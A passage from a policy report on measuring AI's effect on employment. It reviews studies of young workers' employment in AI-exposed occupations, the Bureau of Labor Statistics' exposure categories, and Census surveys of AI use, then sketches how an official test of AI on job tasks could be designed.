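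If neither option is possible, the agency could treat each task as partly public once it has been sent to a company. It could keep a reserve of tasks that no company has received and use a few of them in each round. If a new model did much better on tasks its developer had already received than on equally difficult new ones, the agency would have reason to suspect a leak.

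## Do these measures predict what happens to employment?

So far, exposure scores predict changes in employment somewhat for young workers and very little for the workforce as a whole. In a large set of American payroll records, employment has weakened for people in their early twenties in occupations that score high for exposure to AI. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to this, because higher interest rates and the shift to remote work affected many of the same occupations. Nobody appears to have tested whether graded benchmark scores, such as GDPval's, predict employment.

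### Comparing jobs before and after ChatGPT

Researchers typically rank occupations by an exposure score, often Eloundou and colleagues' beta, and split them into five groups. They then compare how employment changed in the high-scoring and low-scoring groups after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They use the change in the low-scoring groups to estimate what would have happened in the high-scoring groups without AI.

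This comparison works only if employment in both groups would have followed similar paths without AI. A pandemic or a rise in interest rates affects software developers and roofers differently, so much of the debate is about what else changed around 2022.

### The gap for workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known result comes from payroll records held by the company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

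In an August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replaced that figure with a simpler one. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022).

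Only the 16% figure adjusts for what happened to whole firms, so comparing it with the 19% figure doesn't show a trend. Without that adjustment, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The firm-adjusted estimates still point the same way, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that these estimates became more sensitive to the team's choices after it improved its data processing.

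The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from layoffs. Base pay has barely diverged, but ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI.

The pattern holds with five other exposure measures, including Microsoft's applicability scores, but these measures overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. Records of Claude use are more informative, because when the team entered automated use, augmentation and overall use into one calculation, only automated use clearly predicted falling employment among the youngest workers. Interest rates alone would not obviously explain this difference.

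The next table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, again for workers aged 22 to 25. It shows how the gap changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for other differences between occupations.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
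| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't separate these explanations.

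The gap is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms, so some young people may have found work at smaller firms outside it. A government should therefore not apply the 19% finding from this sample to the whole economy.

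### Why the total hardly moves

In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues measured how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch and found a stable labour market. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the acceleration began before AI spread through the workforce. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) also reports no sign that AI exposure was related to changes in employment or unemployment. The lab's tracker still showed no major unemployment from AI in June 2026, according to Kelly's *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (2026).

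Both results can be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall in employment among the young workers in those occupations amounts to at most about 0.6% of all employment in the sample, which is easy to miss in a national total.

The official household survey can't settle the question. Goldschlag warns that it is too small to study groups such as programmers aged 22 to 25, and researchers who use it reach opposite conclusions. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment rose less in more exposed occupations, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. Dominski and Lee (2025) linked higher exposure to lower employment and shorter hours. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) reports their estimate as a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage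 points for every 10 points of exposure. If that were literally true, employment in two occupations 50 points apart in exposure would have diverged by 28 to 42 percentage points in about two years, which is hard to believe when the occupational mix has changed so little.

### Trouble that began before ChatGPT

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that the timing rules out AI as the main cause. They show that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023, when companies had been able to build products on ChatGPT's technology for only about three months.

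They also show how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targeted young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. Everyone gets a year older, nobody replaces the 22-year-olds, and the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. This would explain the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs if hiring fell more in exposed ones, as the advertisements suggest.

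Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found similar timing in unemployment insurance records. In exposed occupations, the risk of claiming benefits began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. When their model allowed exposed jobs to respond differently to interest rates, adding the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. In Sweden, too, the central bank raised rates seven months before the release, and researchers writing in ProMarket found little evidence that ChatGPT affected job advertisements.

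Unemployment claims are a poor way to detect a fall in employment caused by reduced hiring, because graduates who aren't hired usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, but the gap opened before ChatGPT was released, which makes it harder to attribute the gap's origin to AI.

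In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. But their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss what happened to software firms.

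The team's better argument is that the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall. By November 2022, exposed occupations had lost their pandemic gains and returned to roughly their 2018–2019 position relative to other jobs. They have since fallen about 17 points below it. The team accepts that other factors probably explain part of the early decline, since its firm-adjusted estimates become significant only in 2024. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom seem most likely to have started the decline, with AI perhaps adding to it later.

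### Remote work as a rival cause

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation because it affects nearly the same occupations as AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) report a correlation of 0.77 between exposure to AI and exposure to working from home. Remote work could make employers less willing to hire juniors, who are harder to supervise and learn more slowly away from colleagues.

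Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested AI exposure and remote-work exposure separately, a large difference in either (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they tested the two together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply, often to a size that chance could explain.

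Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the ADP payroll records and still found an AI effect. The results may differ because the other team used data from online career profiles. That team also defined "junior" by the seniority of the role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined it by age.

The two causes may also work together. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine pieces that computers could read, which made them easier to hand to AI. If so, the effects of remote work and AI can't be fully separated.

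Whether a government needs to know why employment changed depends on the decision it is making. A careers service that wants to know which young jobseekers may need help can use a score that predicts trouble finding work, whatever the cause. But a ministry choosing between AI training and subsidies for supervised office apprenticeships needs to know the cause, which exposure scores can't identify.

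### What happened to jobs once rated at risk

In the Chicago Fed paper *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared two older sets of scores with changes in employment from 2019 to 2024. Employment grew by 4% in occupations with the highest Microsoft applicability scores and shrank by about 1% in those with the lowest. Among occupations grouped by Frey and Osborne's automation-risk scores, employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, while low-risk occupations did better than both. Average pay rose in all three risk groups.

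These results suggest but do not establish a modest success for Frey and Osborne and a failure for the applicability scores. The comparison covers only about 70 occupations, mostly from the extremes of Microsoft's list. The high-risk average also counts each occupation equally, so it is heavily affected by fashion models, a tiny occupation that grew by 131%. Without fashion models, the average fall would be about 6%, the same as in the moderate-risk group.

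The starting year matters even more. The full period includes the pandemic, and most of it came before ChatGPT. The paper's figures for 2022 to 2024 imply growth of roughly 2% in high-applicability occupations and 6% in low-applicability ones, which reverses the order seen over the full period.

Occupations with similar scores can also have opposite changes in employment. Telemarketers scored 0.40 for applicability and their employment fell by 51%, while sales representatives for services scored 0.46 and their employment grew by 14%.

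### Agreement with a forecast

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) compared observed exposure with official employment projections. Projected growth to 2034 was about 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. At that rate, projected growth for programmers, whose observed exposure is 75%, would be about 4.5 points lower over the decade than for an occupation with no observed exposure.

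This shows that observed exposure, a new measure, is consistent with government economists' projections. It doesn't show that the measure predicts employment, because nobody yet knows how many programmers there will be in 2034. Both could be wrong, or they could agree for reasons unrelated to AI. Clerical work, for instance, was shrinking long before chatbots. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* found that official projections show growth in many exposed professions, such as accounting and engineering, but decline in exposed clerical jobs.

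Future agreement between Massenkoff and McCrory's measure and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections may be even weaker evidence. The Bureau lists the measure among the sources for its own exposure groups. If those groups come to influence the projections, any agreement will be partly due to the measure's influence on them.

The Anthropic researchers also point out that official forecasts have usually got the direction of change right but added little predictive value beyond extending past trends in a straight line. Other predictions have been less accurate. One prominent study judged about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable to moving abroad, but most of those jobs were still growing at a healthy rate a decade later. Massenkoff and McCrory found no significant rise in unemployment among exposed workers. They did find that hiring of young people into exposed jobs had fallen by about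 14%, though this result was barely statistically significant.

### Would benchmark scores do better?

Research on AI benchmarks has stayed separate from research on employment, even though benchmarks test AI directly and so might be expected to predict employment better than raters' opinions do. Dominski and Lee, for example, linked updated ratings to employment, while the Remote Labor Index measures finished projects but not what happens to the people who do such work.

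The existing benchmarks would be a weak test of whether scores predict employment. GDPval covers only 44 occupations, so a correlation with job growth would have to exceed about 0.3 to stand out from chance. Scores based on five public tasks per occupation are also noisy, which would hide a real relationship. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have existed only since autumn 2025, so employment has had little time to change since then.

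Even a perfect benchmark might not predict job losses, because better tools can increase demand for the work. Suppose 100 analysts write 1,000 reports a month and AI halves the time each report takes. The firm then needs only 50 analysts if clients still want 1,000 reports, but 125 if lower prices raise orders to 2,500.

How AI's scores vary across a job's tasks matters too. If AI writes an accountant's expense reports perfectly but can't advise clients, the accountant has more time for advice and may become more valuable to the firm. An AI that is fairly good at every task is a bigger threat to the accountant's job, even if its average score is the same.

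Wages and employment can move in opposite directions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that when technology takes over an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so the occupation may employ fewer people at higher wages. If technology takes over the expert tasks instead, wages may fall. A benchmark can't distinguish these cases if it reports only the share of tasks AI can do.

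In Census Bureau surveys that Goldschlag reviews, more than 95% of firms said AI had not changed how many people they employed. The rest were split about evenly between firms that reported increases and firms that reported cuts.

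## What do statistical agencies measure now?

American statistical agencies rank occupations by exposure to AI, survey firms and workers about their use of it, and count how many people work in each occupation. They do not test how well AI does the work. Their newest product is a set of AI exposure categories, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published on 27 August 2026 with its job projections for 2025 to 2035.

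### How five scores became four groups

BLS combined five free public sources from outside the agency and did not rate any jobs itself. Three are theoretical: the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans; the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues; and *Generative AI and Firm Values* by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the Eloundou rule to O\*NET tasks. The other two, Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure and Tomlinson and colleagues' applicability scores, are based on records of AI use. The table follows BLS's description of all five.

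| Source | What it scores | Who or what did the rating | Date of the AI data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Links between 10 uses of AI and workers' abilities | Online crowd workers | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether AI could halve the time a task takes | People who know AI, and GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Whether AI could halve the time a task takes | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 |
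| Massenkoff and McCrory | Use of Claude for work tasks | Claude | 2025 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Use of Copilot for work activities | Three OpenAI models | Mostly 2024 |

The five scores use different scales, so BLS replaced each one with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower. An occupation that scores higher than 623 of the 831 occupations gets a rank of about 0.75. Eloundou and colleagues publish six versions of their score, and BLS used the median of their six percentile ranks.

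BLS then took the median of each occupation's three theoretical ranks and the median of its two usage ranks. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.62 and usage ranks of 0.80 and 0.40 would have medians of 0.70 and 0.60. Finally, a clustering algorithm sorted all 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure by grouping those with similar pairs of medians. The very high exposure group has 206 occupations, according to TechInformed, or about a quarter of the total.

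One rule from 2023 affects three of the five sources. Eloundou and colleagues and Eisfeldt and colleagues both apply it, and Massenkoff and McCrory's measure builds on the Eloundou ratings. Because the first two studies share the rule, they will probably agree on many jobs. When they do, the index by Felten and colleagues has little effect on the theoretical median, since the median of three numbers always lies between any two of them. For example, if an occupation ranks 0.70 with Eloundou and 0.62 with Eisfeldt, the median will fall between 0.62 and 0.70 whatever its Felten rank.

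The median of two numbers is their average. In the example, the Claude and Copilot records differ widely (0.80 and 0.40), so BLS's method produces 0.60, a value that neither source supports. A careers adviser who sees only the final category can't tell this occupation from one that ranks at 0.60 in both sources.

Some occupations are also missing from some sources. BLS estimated the missing ranks from the other sources and from each occupation's broad group. These estimates make up only 211 of the 4,155 ranks (5%), but they are concentrated in 75 occupations, which on average lack nearly three of their five ranks. The categories for those occupations are therefore mostly educated guesses based on similar work.

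### What "very high" leaves open

All the categories are relative. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation next year, every score would double, but the ranks and categories would not change. A government therefore can't measure how fast AI is improving by comparing categories from one year to the next. The categories are more useful for BLS's stated purpose of helping people compare occupations when planning careers.

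BLS lists other limits. The categories do not separate work that AI might take over from work it might help with. Most of the five sources consider only language models and leave out image and video generation. All five treat a job as a set of independent parts, so they miss bottlenecks, such as a step that only a person can do and that delays all later steps. BLS also warns that low exposure does not make an occupation safe.

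None of the five sources has experts grade finished work. The closest is the Copilot measure's completion rate, which an AI model estimated from the conversations. An occupation could be in the very high group even if AI did most of its tasks badly.

The label reveals little about whether an occupation is projected to gain or lose jobs. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the very high group. TechInformed reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects employment of customer service representatives to fall 5% by 2035, a loss of 141,800 jobs, and employment of web developers to grow nearly 4%, close to the 3.5% that BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) gives for all occupations.

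BLS expects employment to fall more steeply in some older office jobs, by 34% for word processors and typists and by nearly 28% for telephone operators. It cites causes besides AI. For instance, companies are replacing telephone operators with automated phone systems, and typists are losing work partly because colleagues type for themselves.

### How AI enters the ten-year projections

BLS prepares the projections separately from the exposure categories. Its staff extend past trends in the labour force, the economy, industries and occupations, then adjust them for developments the trends may not reflect. BLS says these adjustments are generally conservative.

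Estimates of exposure to AI help staff decide which occupations to study first. Staff also read research and interview experts. The resulting changes to projections are mostly in computing, the arts and media, business and finance, sales, office work and legal services. A high exposure score can prompt a closer look at an occupation without lowering its projection.

AI can raise employment projections as well as lower them. BLS expects employment in computing infrastructure and related services to grow by 25.1%, or 120,400 jobs, partly because of AI adoption. It also expects utilities to grow faster than any other major sector, partly because of AI's electricity use, though this growth amounts to only 58,800 jobs. By comparison, TechInformed reports a projected loss of 752,100 jobs in office and administrative support, which BLS attributes partly to various kinds of automation.

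BLS has several reasons for caution. Its assumption that the future will resemble the past has usually held up well, partly because firms adopt new technology slowly. The agency issues new projections every year, so it can correct a mistake fairly soon. Caution also reduces the risk of counting the same automation twice. If computers have been shrinking clerical work for decades, the past trend already includes some of that decline, and subtracting the full estimated effect of AI would count part of it again.

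This approach disadvantages people who act before BLS corrects its projections. BLS acknowledges that AI may make technology advance faster than it has in the past. If it does, the projections will probably change too slowly, and a student who chose a course in 2026 can't choose again when the agency revises its figures in 2029.

### What firms report

The most frequent official figures on AI come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses in six panels (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). Every two weeks the Bureau sends a nine-minute questionnaire to one panel of about 200,000, so each business receives one every 12 weeks for a year. The Bureau asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to use it within the next six months.

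Goldschlag puts the response rate at 10% to 15%, which means 20,000 to 30,000 replies a round. That is plenty for a national figure, but the detailed results have gaps because the Bureau withholds about 28% of the figures in its state tables to protect firms' confidentiality. The low response rate could also bias the results if firms that use AI are more or less willing to reply.

Firms' expectations about their AI use have been accurate. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% were using it by the end of June. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), based on a longer set of AI questions that the Bureau added to the survey last winter, reports that 18% of firms used AI and 22% expected to within six months. Reported use was between 20.6% and 21.8% from mid-May to late July 2026, according to *Healthcare's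 AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census results by the health consultancy Kent Applied. Asking firms is therefore a reasonable way for a ministry to forecast adoption over the next few months.

When the same researchers weighted firms by their number of employees, the share using AI rose from 18% to 32%, because large firms use AI more. The 32% is the share of workers whose employer uses AI, not the share who use it themselves. A company with 5,000 staff adds all 5,000 to the count even if only one department uses AI.

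The longer questionnaire also covers what firms do with AI. Among firms that use it, 44% use it to help workers with their tasks, 10% use it to replace tasks and 11% report that it created new ones. Of those that automated tasks, 71% said they automated only a small number. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) shows that the share of firms reporting no effect on their total employment rose only slightly, from 94.6% in the winter of 2023–24 to 95.7% two years later.

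For more detail, researchers use the Annual Business Survey, which takes an average of 1 hour and 17 minutes to complete. In its latest request for approval, the Census Bureau (2026) plans for 230,000 respondents. With this survey, researchers can link AI use to a firm's pay, productivity and finances, but it includes AI questions only in some years. The 2023 edition covered 2020 to 2022, and the Bureau released the results in autumn 2024. Almost all of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

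### Seven points from a few words

Until November 2025, the Bureau asked firms in its biweekly survey whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and reported use rose from about 10% to 17%. An insurer that used AI only to screen job applicants could reasonably have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

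Some of that rise was probably real, because the first result with the new wording came about two months after the September figure of 10%. Use later grew by around 0.7 points a month, so real growth might account for one or two points of the rise and the new wording for the rest.

By early October 2026, nearly 11 months after the rewording, the figure had reached 24.6%. Someone who joined the two series would report that AI use had risen from 10% to almost 25% in just over a year, but nearly half of that increase would be due to the rewording rather than to adoption.

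Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would not make them comparable with the new ones, because the change affected some firms more than others. A chart by the software developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows use among firms with at least 250 employees rising from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026. The later figure is 2.5 times the earlier one, though the increase includes a few months of real growth. The broader question may have mattered more to large firms because they have more departments that don't directly produce anything, such as personnel and legal.

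The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Less than three weeks later, the Bureau began asking firms about their use of "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also replaced the examples of machine learning and voice recognition with more familiar uses, such as marketing, coding and customer service.

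This change seems to have had little effect so far. Reported use was 24.6% in the last round before it and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The figure had sometimes moved by more than that between rounds when the question stayed the same, as in February 2026, when it fell from 18.9% to 17.5%. But each round surveys a different one of six panels, and only two had answered the new version by then. All six will have answered it after 12 weeks.

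The second rewording might matter more as a precedent. Statisticians normally test a new question before they use it, and a good test takes longer than three weeks. A government that wants a data series that is comparable over time has to protect it from decisions made for unrelated reasons, including changes in official vocabulary.

### What workers report

Surveys of workers give higher figures. In March 2026, the Census Bureau's Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey asked people whether they had ever used AI at work for any of 11 tasks. About 55% of workers had, according to *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). The most common use was searching for information or technical help, at 37%, followed by writing and generating ideas, each at 32%.

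Many of these people use it only occasionally. In the previous week, 24% of them had used AI every day, 46% on at least one day but not all, and 30% not at all. Multiplying these shares by 55% gives three different answers to the question of how many workers use AI:

- 55% have used it at work at some point
- about 39% used it in the past week
- about 13% used it every day that week

All three come from the same respondents. A minister could quote the survey correctly and make AI look either universal or marginal.

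The Bureau also asked people who had used AI in the past week how much longer their work would have taken without it. A quarter said less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, and 30% said three hours or more. Another 10% said AI had saved them no time, and 3% said it had made their work take longer. These figures are rough because respondents were estimating how a week without AI would have gone, but they are the closest thing to an official measure of AI's effect on individual work.

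The 11 tasks are broad and don't correspond to O\*NET's lists. A bookkeeper and a nurse who both "summarise information" give the same answer, although their work and the consequences of a mistake are very different. An agency could not use these results to identify which of a nurse's tasks involve AI.

The Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the monthly unemployment rate, has no questions about AI. Its sample is 60,000 eligible households, the same as in 1981. Population growth alone doesn't make the survey less precise, but the falling response rates reported by the Bureau of Labor Statistics do.

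The American Time Use Survey may soon provide more useful data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) proposed in July to add AI questions to the survey, in which people account for a full 24 hours. The agency wants to run the questions for two years from January 2027, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). The results would connect AI use with time spent on work, housework, study and leisure. That would help with a basic weakness of exposure scores, which count tasks but don't measure how long they take. However, a diary entry for "work" may not show the individual tasks.

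The table sets out how the main surveys differ.

| Survey | Sample | Delay | AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | About 200,000 firms every two weeks | Less than a month | Use in the past two weeks, expected use, and two longer sets since 2023 |
| Annual Business Survey | 230,000 firms in the latest plan, more in some earlier years | About two years | Only in some years |
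| Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey | Households, every two months | About five months for the March 2026 article | Use for 11 tasks, frequency, time saved |
| Current Population Survey | 60,000 households a month | Weeks | None |
| American Time Use Survey | People who keep a one-day diary | n/a | Planned from January 2027 |

### Comparing countries

Definitions cause even more trouble in comparisons between countries. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, covers firms with at least ten workers, while the American survey includes the smallest employers. Statistics Canada has asked firms about their use of AI over 12 months, whereas the American survey asks about two weeks. A company that tried AI once in the spring would count as a user in Canada all year, but in the United States only if the survey asked about the two weeks in which it used AI. The gap between two countries'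 published figures therefore reflects differences between the surveys as well as any real difference in adoption.

Using the same questionnaire in each country avoids most of these problems. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The team includes economists from the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, but the results are not official statistics.

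The American part of that survey found that 78% of firms used AI, over four times the Census Bureau's 17% to 18% at around the same time. Some of the gap comes from the survey's broader definition of AI. Goldschlag notes that it included robotics and autonomous vehicles, and that 54% of the American firms used language models to generate text. That is still three times the Census figure. The rest of the gap may exist because senior executives know more about their firms than whoever fills in a government form, or because firms interested in AI were more willing to take part.

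The two surveys agree much more closely on jobs. Nine in ten of the executives reported that AI had no effect on employment over the past three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, whereas employees expected a rise of 0.5%. The agreement on past effects is reassuring for a government because it holds even though the surveys disagree widely about how many firms use AI.

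### The quantity nobody publishes

Outcomes have by far the longest official record of the four quantities that a government might track. BLS publishes employment and pay by occupation every year, and governments can match these figures to a list of jobs exposed to AI. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) used an earlier BLS list of 18 occupations expected to be affected by AI. Their combined employment, about 10 million, fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%.

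The total combines large gains and losses. A fall of 0.2% is about 20,000 jobs, but customer service representatives alone lost well over 100,000. The other 17 occupations together must have gained roughly that many, helped by rapid growth in medical secretaries and assistants. The official data record these changes accurately but don't measure how much of the change was due to AI.

There is also an official series on AI use, with a break in November 2025 and perhaps another in October 2026. Official figures on exposure to AI have been published once, using scores that others produced. No American agency appears to publish regular figures on how well AI performs job tasks. The OECD's capability indicators are the nearest official equivalent, but they are based on experts' judgements rather than graded work.

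Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) have to rely on interviews and outside studies to judge whether AI can do an occupation's work to an acceptable standard. Some of those studies are by people who work for the companies that sell the models.

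## How could an official test of AI on job tasks be designed?

An official test would have AI models do a sample of job tasks and use the results to estimate how well the models would do on all such tasks. This is a problem in survey statistics, much like estimating unemployment from a sample of households. No government appears to have published a complete design, so the sample sizes and budgets below are illustrations.

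### What officials have proposed

The OECD project that Staneva describes aims for five to ten measures, repeated at regular intervals, that compare AI with people.

As introduced by four U.S. senators in 2025, the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run at least one prize competition for benchmarks of how well AI can automate or assist with job tasks. NIST would have to favour designs that avoid contamination and on which scores don't quickly reach a ceiling. The bill would authorise $7 million for this over five years.

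NIST has also announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, which is a useful precedent for keeping job tasks secret. NIST told potential participants that the first three subjects are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet cover office work.

### Which tasks to sample

A sampling frame is the complete list from which statisticians draw a sample. O\*NET is the obvious starting point, even though its lists go out of date. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) began with O\*NET's 18,796 tasks in 923 occupations and used GPT-4o to filter them for computer work, which left 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations. The filter sometimes excluded occupations widely seen as exposed to AI, such as nursing. An agency would need people to check these exclusions, because tasks missing from the frame can't be sampled.

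Excluding tasks also limits what the score means. Suppose AI succeeds on 60% of the tasks in a frame that covers 54% of O\*NET's list. Its success rate on the full list could then be anywhere from 32% to 78%, depending on how it would do on the excluded tasks. An agency could publish this range beside the score.

O\*NET lists types of task, but nobody has a list of every individual piece of work, such as the millions of letters adjusters write. An agency could therefore sample in two stages, first choosing O\*NET tasks at random within each occupation and then collecting real examples of each. It could ask randomly chosen workers for the last piece of work of that type they finished, because people who choose what to submit, as GDPval's experts did, may pick their most interesting projects.

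Small occupations need more than their proportional share of the sample. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers, sampling 53 occupational groups in proportion to the square root of their size, then reweighted the answers to match the workforce. Under this rule, a group with 100 times as many workers gets only ten times the sample. If a test divided 1,100 tasks between two such groups, the smaller one would get 100 tasks, compared with about 11 under proportional sampling.

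### How much each task counts

An occupation's score is a weighted mean of its task scores:

occupation's score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here, s is AI's score on a task, w is the task's weight, and n is the number of tasks. The table shows how much the weights can matter, using invented figures for an insurance adjuster with three tasks.

| Task | AI's score | Importance (1–5) | Times a month | Hours a month |
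|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to policyholders | 80% | 3 | 60 | 30 |
| Deciding claims | 60% | 5 | 30 | 90 |
| Preparing for trials | 20% | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Occupation's score with these weights | | 52% | 73% | 62% |

Researchers have weighted tasks in several ways. Lee and colleagues used O\*NET's importance ratings, which were missing for 846 of the 18,797 tasks and for every task in 26 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues averaged three of O\*NET's ratings and replaced missing ratings with the occupation's mean. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) used estimates of each task's share of the occupation, based on workers' answers about relevance and frequency.

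Hours seem best for most government purposes, because they show how much of the working week AI could affect. O\*NET doesn't record them, but the workers who supply examples could also report how long each type of task takes them.

The agency then has to combine the scores for different occupations. Suppose AI scores 40% on the work of 9 million clerks and 80% on the work of 1 million analysts, who earn three times as much. The average is 44% if the agency weights by employment and 50% if it weights by total pay. A training ministry would probably want the first figure and a finance ministry the second.

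Employment data are sometimes too coarse to show how many people work in each specialty within an occupation. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) had no such figures for detailed specialties, so it gave those within the same occupation equal weight. Its main sample of 754 occupations still covered 92% of the jobs in the national data.

Whatever weights the agency chooses, it should keep them fixed for several rounds. Otherwise the national score could rise simply because more people had become analysts.

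### The people AI is compared with

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same tasks, instructions and tools as AI. It recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which makes sense for testing general mental abilities. A test of job tasks instead needs people who do the job, because most adults can't, for example, prepare an insurer's accounts. They should be ordinary practitioners, chosen at random where possible, since GDPval's highly accomplished experts set an unusually high standard.

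Two practitioners could do each task separately. Graders would then compare the AI's work with one person's, and the two people's work with each other. They would also mark each piece of work as acceptable or not, to measure how often people fail, which a win rate doesn't show.

The graders should work in the occupation and not know who produced each deliverable. The agency could also include a few deliberately faulty deliverables to check whether graders notice the faults, since altered data could pass many of the software tests that Hua and colleagues audited.

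AI graders would save less money than their low price suggests. Statisticians can combine many AI grades with a smaller random sample of expert grades, which they use to correct the AI's bias. The savings depend on how closely the AI and expert grades agree. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. Assuming no ties and a 50% win rate, that is a correlation of about 0.32, which would reduce the number of expert grades needed by at most a tenth (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

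### Which models to test, and how often

A government needs results for the cheaper models that firms use as well as for the leading ones. The test could run each model twice, once in a standard scaffold that stays the same from year to year and once in a scaffold its developer recommends. The standard scaffold makes results comparable, while the developer's shows what a well-equipped firm could achieve.

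Reporting only the best model's score tends to overstate its performance. Suppose four models are equally good and each score has a margin of error of 5 points. The highest of the four scores will be about 2.6 points too high on average, because it partly reflects luck. An agency can avoid this by using half of the tasks to pick the best model and publishing that model's score on the other half.

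The agency could run the full test once a year, which would be often enough for setting training budgets and projecting employment. For regulators, it could also test important new models on a few hundred tasks within weeks of release and publish the results with a wider margin of error.

### What the margin of error should cover

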